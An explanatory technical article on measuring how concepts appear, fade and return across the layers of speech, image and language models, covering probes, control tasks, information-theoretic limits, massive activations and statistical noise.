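# How concepts appear, fade and return across the layers of neural networks

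## Reading concepts from the layers of a network

In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) studied a 24-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns from recorded speech. They found that the identity of a speech sound is about as easy to read from layer 11 as from layers 18 and 19, but harder to read from the layers in between.

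A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Reading a concept from a layer means collecting the numbers it produces for many inputs and testing whether they can be used to identify some property of those inputs, such as which sound a speaker made or whether a sentence contains a negation. Researchers repeat the test at every layer and plot the result against depth. The curve can help people choose the layers at which to monitor a language model for signs of deception or change its behaviour from the inside.

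*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, even if it matches no human category. Layer-by-layer experiments need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property with labelled positive and negative examples, because a reading can't be scored without labels.

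### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, and so is the main part of wav2vec 2.0. A transformer processes its input in pieces. In a language model these are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in a speech model they are short frames of audio. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding, which is a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer then produces an updated vector at each token position, and these vectors are the layer's activations.

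A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can take in something about an earlier word. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that running vector the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling,

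$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The stream at layer 20 is therefore the original embedding plus everything that twenty layers have added to it.

In such a stream, information persists unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) do this, perhaps because the stream has limited space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have contributed outnumber the dimensions 100 to 1. Still, given the additive design, one might expect a concept to stay readable once it appears, which is why its fading needs explaining.

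Attention also makes it harder to choose which positions in the input to read. Pasad and colleagues point out that, as depth increases, a short stretch of speech can gain information from the rest of the utterance, and can lose information when it is no longer located in that stretch. A curve across layers therefore depends on the position as well as the concept, and studies differ in which positions they use. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, reads language models at the last token of each text. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages over all tokens, and Pasad and colleagues average over the middle third of each speech sound to limit the influence of its neighbours.

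Papers also number layers differently. Henry counts the output of the first transformer block as layer 0, while Pasad and colleagues use layer 0 for the output of the stage before the transformer. "Layer 10" therefore means the eleventh block in Henry's paper and the tenth in Pasad and colleagues'.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which have no tokens. Their activations form a grid of image locations, each with multiple channels, and researchers flatten or average the grid before reading concepts from it.

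### Four kinds of reader

The most common tool for reading concepts from a layer is the linear probe, a classifier of the form $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers fit the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the network, then report accuracy on held-out examples. The weights also define a concept direction, along which positive and negative examples separate.

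A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because a probe with many weights and few examples can fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues recommend the control task, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the real probe scores 90% and the control scores 85%, the 90% is weak evidence that the layer encodes the concept. A concept is linearly decodable when the probe clearly beats such a baseline. Even then, the result shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

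Henry avoids training altogether and measures how far apart the two classes lie relative to their spread:

$$S(\ell)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{mean}_A-\mathrm{mean}_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_A+\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_B\right)/2}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the average activation of the positive examples and that of the negative ones. The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates within a class. In a toy layer with two numbers per activation, if the positive examples average (4, 3) and the negative ones (1, −1), the averages lie 5 apart. If the variances sum to 3 in the positive class and 5 in the negative class, the denominator is √4 = 2 and S is 2.5. If the distance doubles to 10 at the next layer while the summed variances grow to 20 and 30, the denominator becomes √25 = 5 and S drops to 2. S drops because the spread within the classes grew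 faster than the distance between their averages, which the distance alone would not show.

Henry warns that S need not track linear separability, because it combines the spread in all directions. For example, two layers could both have bell-shaped classes whose averages lie 5 apart and whose total variance is 25 each, so that S is 1 in both. In one layer, 24 of the 25 units of variance lie at right angles to the line between the averages. The averages are then five standard deviations apart along that line, and a linear probe gets about 99% of cases right. In the other layer, the 24 units lie along the line, so the averages are about one standard deviation apart and the best linear probe gets about 70% right. S and probe accuracy can therefore peak at different layers of the same network.

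Clustering brings in the labels only at the end. Pasad and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a chosen number of centres, to sort about 187,000 segments of speech into 500 clusters. They assigned some 7,600 fresh segments to the nearest cluster and calculated the mutual information between the cluster C and the label Y, which was one of 39 phones (individual speech sounds):

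$$I(C;Y)=\sum_{c,y}p(c,y)\,\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

The score is zero when knowing a segment's cluster does not help to guess its phone, and about 3.6 when the cluster fully determines the phone. A concept that scores well is clusterable, which is a stricter requirement than being decodable, because k-means groups vectors by their largest differences, whatever those differences represent. If the vectors varied more with the speaker's voice than with the phone, the clusters would group segments by voice and the phone score would be low, even where a linear probe could still identify the phone.

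A sparse autoencoder also learns without labels. It approximates an activation h as a combination of entries from a large dictionary D, h ≈ Dz. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients z, so most coefficients are zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. To read a concept, a researcher looks for a feature that is active on the positive examples and inactive on the negative ones. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the concept is missing. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. They also report that 10 to 50% of the features in poorly tuned autoencoders can be dead, meaning that they almost never activate.

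### Refitted and fixed readers

Researchers can use any of these tools to track a concept across layers in two ways. A refitted reader is fitted again at every layer, with a new probe, new class averages or new clusters. Its curve shows whether the concept is readable at each layer, in whatever form it takes there. A fixed reader is fitted at one layer and applied unchanged to the others, so its curve shows whether the concept has the same form in those layers as in the one where the reader was fitted.

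Two tools for tracking a language model's next-word prediction illustrate the difference. The logit lens takes the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens and applies it to every earlier layer. It often reads early layers badly because their activations may not be in the same format as the last layer's. The tuned lens uses the same matrix but first applies a correction learned separately for each layer, which makes it a refitted reader.

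*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe for a model's preferences at each layer and tests it at every layer. In the resulting grid, the diagonal holds the results for refitted probes and the other cells hold those for fixed probes. From layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at any layer predicts well at any other. Probes transfer poorly between the early and late halves of the network, in both directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry's companion paper, measures how much a concept's direction turns between the start and end of the stretch of layers where the concept takes shape. Across 493 concept-model pairs, the mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. With a probe fixed at the start of such a stretch, a concept could seem to have faded when its direction had only turned.

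### The shapes of a depth curve

A concept's curve across the layers can take three important shapes. A steady rise climbs towards the last layer. A rise and fall has one peak before the last layer, which means the concept has faded without a detectable return. A dip and recovery falls from a peak and climbs again at a later layer. Only this shape counts as a return.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a tenth of the ImageNet photograph collection and fitted probes at several depths. Probe accuracy for "snakes" rose with depth throughout. In the same networks, accuracy for a texture, the transition from a finely patterned area to a smooth one, was highest at intermediate layers and comparatively low at both ends. The test set for the texture held only 20 images,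 so a single image changes the accuracy by five points. This rise and fall is still believable, because earlier work on a different network had found neurons for the texture in the intermediate layers and not in the first or last ones.

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, may be an example of dip and recovery. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the model's probe scores for "reasoning", measured relative to layer 0, are below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recover at layer 15.

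Almost any curve has small wobbles, so a dip has to be deeper than the noise to count as real. Pasad and colleagues repeated each measurement on four samples and found that mutual information typically varied by less than 0.07. Henry merges two neighbouring peaks when the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the highest peak.

Summary statistics can hide the shape of an accuracy curve. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reduces each curve to its mean accuracy, its peak, the layer where the peak occurs and a "centre of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy. A five-layer network with accuracies of 60, 90, 60, 90 and 60% has the same mean (72%) and centre of mass (the third layer) as one with 60, 70, 100, 70 and 60%, but only in the first does accuracy fall and then rise again.

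### The older expectation of a steady rise

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a way to take measurements anywhere in a network. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe at each measuring point of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Another large classifier, Inception v3, showed the same gradual improvement, as did a small network for handwritten digits, apart from one minor irregularity.

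Probe accuracy in ResNet-50 may rise with depth partly because later probes receive more numbers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left the probe at the input with 3 numbers and the probe at the last block with 2,048. This difference cannot explain all of the improvement, since the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks with 1,024 channels each. Some improvement with depth also occurs without training the network. In the untrained digit network, the error already dropped from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers.

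A rise of this kind means that information about the concept has become easier to read, not that the network has added any. By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) if Z depends on X only through Y, so a deeper layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them. In a transformer, the inequality applies to all token positions of a layer taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions.

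These probes tested for the same classes that the networks had learned to output. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations that feed it towards making those classes linearly separable. Konz and colleagues suggest the same reason for their snakes curve, since snakes are an ImageNet class and the texture is not. A steady rise for the training labels is therefore weak evidence that other concepts will also rise steadily.

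*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to concepts outside the training labels. Its technique, TCAV, lets a user define a concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things, and fits a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on those examples from its activations on random images. On held-out images, accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for abstract concepts such as objects increased in the higher layers. The result fits the idea that networks work through fixed stages, from simple properties to abstract ones, but colour was still readable in the layers where objects had become readable.

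## What a dip and a recovery can mean

When a concept's curve falls and then rises again, the network may have dropped the concept and later rebuilt it, but other causes can produce the same curve. The information may have moved to another token position, or stayed where it was in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The concept's direction may have changed while the probe stayed fixed. Other dimensions may have grown large enough to obscure the concept in the measurement, or the dip may be sampling noise. Each cause has a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

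### What a recovery rules out

The data processing inequality narrows the options before anyone runs an experiment. Let C be the concept and $H_\ell$ the full state of layer $\ell$, meaning the vectors at all token positions together. The network computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so $H_{\ell+1}$ has nothing to add about C for anyone who already has $H_\ell$. Expanding the information that the two layers jointly hold about C, first in one order and then in the other, gives

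$$I(C;H_{\ell+1}) = I(C;H_\ell) - I(C;H_\ell \mid H_{\ell+1}) \le I(C;H_\ell).$$

The subtracted term is the information that the layer destroys, and it cannot be negative. If a probe can read a concept at layer 20, the full state at layer 12 held at least as much information about it as layer 20 does, even if the curve was low there. A real recovery therefore shows that the network never deleted the recovered information from the full state. If the curve falls and does not recover, the network may have deleted the information.

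The inequality applies only to the layer as a whole, so the information at a single position can still rise. Suppose position 1 holds a value c and position 2 holds an unrelated value a. If attention copies c into position 2, the information about c at position 2 rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the layer's total stays at 1 bit. A later MLP could subtract c from position 2, and a later attention head could copy it from position 1 again. A probe at position 2 would then show a rise, a dip and a recovery, while the layer's total stayed constant.

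It also says nothing about how easy the information is to read, as with the photograph of the lion and its raw bytes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this ease a measure. They fix a set V of predictors that a reader may use and define the usable information as

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach with X as its input, and $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach with no input. When V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. When V contains only linear probes, usable information can go up as well as down from one layer to the next. A depth curve from a linear probe tracks this second quantity.

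### Information at another token position

A researcher can check whether the information has moved by fitting the same kind of probe at other positions, starting with the words that express the concept. Garg and Shani (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a probe trained on unedited captions would predict the new relation. Their score is accuracy minus chance, so with 16 relations it can't exceed 0.938.

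At the final layer, the score was 0.930 at the tokens of the relation word and 0.070 at the end-of-text token, whose vector CLIP uses to represent the whole caption. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.093, and simple word counts gave 0.372. The score at the end-of-text token stayed low even with a nonlinear probe. Anyone who probed only that token would have concluded that CLIP barely represents the relation.

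The high score at the relation word is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe there only has to identify the word, not work out which object is on which. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in the captions but kept the same words, a probe at the end-of-text token distinguished the original captions from the swapped ones 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can also lose information about the words themselves in this way. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of two Llama models to identify the current token or a nearby one. At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes became poor at identifying both that token and the ones before it. This did not happen at other tokens.

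In a decoder-only language model, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, the information is almost certainly still present at the position during a dip, in a strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of such a model. Their proof relies on the network being a smooth function of its weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that would give them identical vectors form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation almost surely misses that set, and gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into it.

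Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer they tested. Some vectors were still very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two of them was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, using a second method that takes the vectors at every position of a layer. Recovering a prompt from the last-token vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as computational, since the right answer is unique.

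So for a decoder-only model, "the information has left this position" is best taken to mean that no practical reader can retrieve it there. In such a model, an unlimited reader could perfectly recover, at every layer, any concept determined by the text up to that position, so the dips in depth curves come from the limits that researchers place on their readers. The theorem doesn't cover models such as wav2vec 2.0, whose attention runs in both directions.

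### Information that a linear probe cannot read

A small example shows how far a linear reading can fall without any loss of information. Let a and c be independent values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One layer holds both values, and the next keeps a but replaces c with the product a × c. The layer after that multiplies the product by a, which brings c back because a × a is always 1.

| State | Information about c | Best linear accuracy | Distance between class averages |
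|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 1 bit | 100% | 2 |
| (a, a × c) | 1 bit | 75% | 0 |
| (a, c) | 1 bit | 100% | 2 |

In the middle state, the cases with c = +1 sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with c = −1 sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square. A straight line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Both classes average to (0, 0), so the distance between their averages is zero, and so is Henry's separation measure S.

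A probe trained in the usual way does even worse than 75%. Logistic regression minimises log loss, which is lowest here when all weights are zero and the probe gives every case a probability of one half. The linearly usable information therefore goes from 1 bit to 0 and back to 1, while the mutual information stays the same. A probe that could also use the product of the two coordinates, refitted at each layer, would score 100% at all three layers.

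To test whether a dip comes from nonlinear encoding, we can fit a nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, and see whether the dip disappears. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures the difference at each layer with the probe gap, $\Delta(\ell) = A_{\mathrm{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell)$, which is the accuracy of an MLP probe minus that of a linear one. If nonlinear encoding causes the dip, the gap should widen where linear accuracy falls and narrow where it recovers.

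Using an MLP probe sometimes changes the height of the accuracy curve but not its shape. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language and vision-language models for direction and orientation. MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B their accuracy still rose over layers 1 to 20 and declined over layers 21 to 28. Nonlinear encoding, at least of a kind that this MLP could learn, doesn't explain that decline.

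*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a more even split. Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, adding a vector to the activations made the model perform the task, although the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, but no tool Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. In those five, the answer may be absent until the added vector triggers its computation, or the MLP may have been too weak to find it.

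### Probe capacity and control tasks

A stronger probe, however, may learn the task from the labels instead of reading the concept from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve it only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

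On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real tags, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, which reduced selectivity to 4.5. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, didn't reliably increase selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

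Correcting for a probe's ability to memorise can reverse the direction of a depth curve. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the accuracy of a linear probe for grammatical category fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity, which corrects for memorisation, rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to access, which helps a probe to memorise. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect a fading of word identity rather than of grammatical category.

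Selectivity isn't a neutral way to compare layers either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's central assumption, that the representation contains no information about the control task because the labels are random, so control accuracy comes from the probe alone. In the paper's experiments, a prompting-based method was the least selective of three by this measure but the most selective by another test. The random labels depend on the word, and the layers do contain information about the word. If that information becomes harder to access with depth, control accuracy falls and selectivity rises even when the concept has not changed. Plotting both accuracies at each layer is safer than plotting only their difference.

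Control tasks are still good at catching false positives. In Nadaf's study, probes for the task of naming an object's colour ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but the control task showed that the probes for all six models were relying on how common each answer was.

### A direction that turns under a fixed reader

A linear probe fitted at one layer can become less accurate at later layers even when a refitted probe would work as well as ever. Suppose the two classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in every direction, and their averages lie four standard deviations apart. A probe fitted at that layer is about 98% accurate. If the line between the averages turns by an angle θ at a later layer, the averages are only 4 cos θ standard deviations apart along the fixed probe's direction. Its accuracy falls to 84% at 60 degrees and to chance at 90 degrees.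 Henry found an average turn of 73 degrees between the start and end of a concept's formation, which would reduce the accuracy to 72%. If the direction later turned back, the fixed probe's accuracy would dip and recover, while a refitted probe's would stay flat.

If refitting the reader at the layer where the dip occurs restores accuracy, the information was still there in linear form. Measures such as S, which recompute class averages at every layer, cannot dip merely because a direction has turned.

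A shift in the activations can have the same effect even if the concept's direction does not turn. A fixed probe has a threshold as well as a direction, and if a layer adds the same large vector to every activation, both classes may end up on one side of the threshold. Refitting only the threshold would then restore the probe's accuracy. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a version of this problem in Gemma 3-4B. They read concepts from the signs of activations after subtracting an average, and the average over single tokens gave different signs from the average over running text for 48.5% of the dimensions. Their best single feature was 5.9 points less accurate than a trained sparse autoencoder, and switching to the running-text average cut the gap to 1.8 points.

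Nadaf checked 14 cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed, using a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. The tuned lens closed the gap between the two methods in only one case. This is good evidence against simple changes of scale and offset as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a rotation, which mixes coordinates and so can't be undone by correcting each one separately.

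### Other dimensions that grow

Some measures fall because of changes unrelated to the concept. If two classes have averages 2 apart and a total within-class variance of 4, then S = 2/√4 = 1. If the within-class variance along an unrelated dimension then grows by 96, the averages are still 2 apart, but S falls to 2/√100 = 0.2. A linear probe can give that dimension a weight of zero and classify just as well as before. If the added variance disappears at a later layer, S recovers.

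Comparing S with a probe at the same layers reveals this cause, as does rescaling every dimension to the same variance before computing S. The same problem can affect clustering. It can also affect probes somewhat, because most researchers penalise large weights, and a concept that occupies a small range of values needs large weights.

In speech models, a concept can account for very little of the variance in a layer's activations and still be readable. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual probe by predicting a model's activations from known features of the input. It then removed one set of features at a time and measured how much less of the variance the rest could explain. In a version of wav2vec 2.0 tuned to identify speakers, removing the phonetic features made almost no difference from about layer 7 onwards. Yet linear probes could still identify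 speech sounds in the top layers well above the baseline, though less accurately than in the middle layers. A measure based on total variance would have shown almost no phonetic information in those top layers.

#### Massive activations and the compression valley

Language models contain an extreme example of uneven scale. At a few token positions, usually the first, the activations become hundreds or thousands of times larger than elsewhere. These are called massive activations, and Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connected them to a well-known dip in the middle layers. They stack the vectors of all tokens in a text into a matrix X and calculate its entropy,

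$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the matrix's strength along its j-th main direction and $\lVert X \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared strengths. High entropy means that the vectors spread over many directions, and low entropy means that a few directions dominate. In many language models this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern known as a compression valley.

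A single token can cause a dip in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. If a text has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, its entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the first vector then grows to length 1,000, the entropy drops to about 0.002 bits, although the other 99 vectors haven't changed.

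The measurements fit this account. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within layers 0 to 5, and the entropy dropped below 0.5 bits at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. To test for causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Attention heads also stopped concentrating on the first token, as 85% to 100% of them had before.

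The recovery happens because the vectors of the other tokens grow while the first token's vector mostly keeps its size. The growth starts at 40 to 60% of depth, and over roughly the last 15% of the layers, the ratio of the first token's vector size to that of the others drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the start of the process to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where a rescaling step and the MLP together enlarge the first token's vector. After that layer, the vector stays nearly the same across later layers and different inputs, so it contains almost no information about the text.

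Concepts can stay readable when entropy dips. Linear probes for question answering and sentiment reached their highest accuracy at 25 to 75% of depth, where entropy was low. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer that compression helps such tasks by discarding irrelevant detail. That may be right, but they tracked entropy, attention and vector length in their ablation, so it doesn't show whether the probes' peak depends on the massive activations. As the 100-token example shows, the entropy of the whole matrix can collapse even when the vectors that a probe reads don't change.

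Massive activations can still distort concept measures when researchers average over all tokens, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* does. If the first token's vector has length 1,000, it contributes 100 to the average of a 10-token text and 50 to that of a 20-token text. Differences in text length would then create a huge variance along one direction, and S would fall as in the example above. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem.

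### One network, two shapes

Nalagatla and colleagues produced a flat curve and a U-shaped curve from the same layers of the same four language models. They ran each vocabulary token by itself through each model and kept only the sign of each residual-stream dimension. For 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, they scored how well each dimension separates the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. If $p^+$ is the share of the concept's tokens with a positive sign in that dimension and $p^-$ is the share among all other tokens, the score is $(1 + |p^+ - p^-|)/2$. For example, shares of 90% and 15% give a score of 0.875.

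The best dimension for each concept, averaged over the concepts, scored almost the same at every depth.

| Depth | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3.5-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 75% | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| 100% | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 0.866 |

Across all layers, scores ranged from 0.848 to 0.915, and no model's scores varied by more than 0.056. Random sets of tokens scored only about 0.65. That baseline is well above 0.5 because the best of several thousand dimensions will always score fairly well by chance.

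Nalagatla and colleagues produced the second curve without concept labels. For each of a fixed set of seed tokens, they found the tokens with the most similar sign patterns, split these neighbours into clusters and counted the clusters that passed a statistical test. The number of concepts found this way was high near the input, fell to a low at 22 to 33% of depth in all four models, and recovered in the later layers.

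Detection uses labels to search thousands of dimensions for one that works, and it starts a new search at each layer. Discovery works only if a concept's tokens have similar signs across all the dimensions, so anything else that affects the signs can break up the groups. A concept can therefore be decodable without being clusterable, and here that difference is large enough for discovery to dip and recover while the detection curve shows no corresponding change. Growth in the magnitude of the values cannot explain the dip, because it doesn't change their signs.

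Both curves come from tokens without context, so they show what a model associates with isolated words and give little evidence about concepts it has to work out from a sentence. The discovery curve also measures how many groups a procedure finds, rather than how readable any one concept is.

### Sampling noise

If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test set has n examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 75% accuracy on 200 examples, this is 3.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 81%. Reducing the standard error to one point requires 1,875 examples.

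Comparing two layers is somewhat easier than this suggests, because researchers normally test both on the same examples, and only those that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that out of 200 examples, only the earlier layer's probe is right on 14, and only the later layer's is right on 6. Accuracy has dropped by 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. Treating the two measurements as independent would have given a standard error of about 4.3. Even with the smaller standard error, this drop is weak evidence of a real dip.

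Searching a whole curve for dips increases the risk of mistaking noise for a real one. If a 32-layer model had a flat true curve and each layer's error were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest measurements would average about four standard errors, or 12 points with 200 examples. In practice, errors are correlated across layers, which narrows the gap, but the lowest point of a noisy curve will still tend to look like a dip. The same effect inflates the score of a layer that researchers choose because it scored high. An error at one layer can create both the fall and the recovery. Researchers can check for this by noting the layers of the peak, the trough and the recovery, then measuring those three again on fresh examples.

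Garg and Shani tested CLIP's sensitivity to word order by swapping objects. Accuracy peaked at 60.2% at layer 5 and ended at 57.4% at layer 12. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 53.5% to 61.0%, which includes the peak, so the data are compatible with no decline. By contrast, Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 pairs of features and activations for each speech model. When they repeated the analysis of the base model with ten more random samples, the 95% intervals for the differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide.

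## Language models: several peaks and changing directions

For most uses of a language model's activations, an earlier layer works better than the last. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used every layer of several models to turn texts into vectors, and scored each layer on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for transformers that read from left to right, such as Pythia and Llama 3, for BERT, which reads in both directions, and for Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention.

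A likely reason, suggested by Skean and colleagues, is that the last layer becomes too specialised in the pretraining task, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. By contrast, the probes in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers tested for the same labels the classifiers were trained to predict.

An average over 32 tasks reveals little about any one concept, though, and it can hide a dip.

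### A dip in the middle layers

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of benchmarks and found a low point in the middle layers. The study tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models tuned to represent whole texts as vectors. Scores for classification, retrieval and text similarity generally rose through the early layers, fell or stalled at around 40 to 60% of depth, and recovered near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. Reranking scores stayed flat and clustering scores mostly rose, so the disagreement with Skean and colleagues may come partly from the mix of tasks and partly from the choice of models.

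Some of the dip may also come from the measurement. In a second test, Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares many of its words but has a different meaning. A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The pass rate often dipped in the middle layers when each text was represented by the average of its token vectors, but stagnated or rose slowly over those layers when only the last token's vector was used. We would expect this difference if the average picked up the massive activation at the first token. However, Rizwan and colleagues report a similar dip in a model whose entropy stays roughly constant with depth, so massive activations probably don't fully explain it.

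Rizwan and colleagues' probes for the current token's identity avoid the averaging problem because they read one position at a time. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before dropping again near the end. They fitted a new probe at every layer, so a change in direction can't explain this dip and recovery. Token identity seems to become harder to read linearly and then easier again.

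Sentiment shows a smaller dip in SEDD, one of four diffusion language models that *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tests with linear probes. These models generate text by repeatedly refining a corrupted version of it. In SEDD, probe accuracy fell from 81.5% at layer 0 to between 77% and 79% at layers 1 to 5, then rose through layers 6 to 11. MDLM, which has the same 12-layer architecture, showed no such dip, and its accuracy rose from 80.9% at layer 0 to 82.2% at layer 4 and about 84% in the last layers. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the dip. The paper suggests that SEDD's training method disrupts the structure of the pretrained embeddings, which later layers then rebuild.

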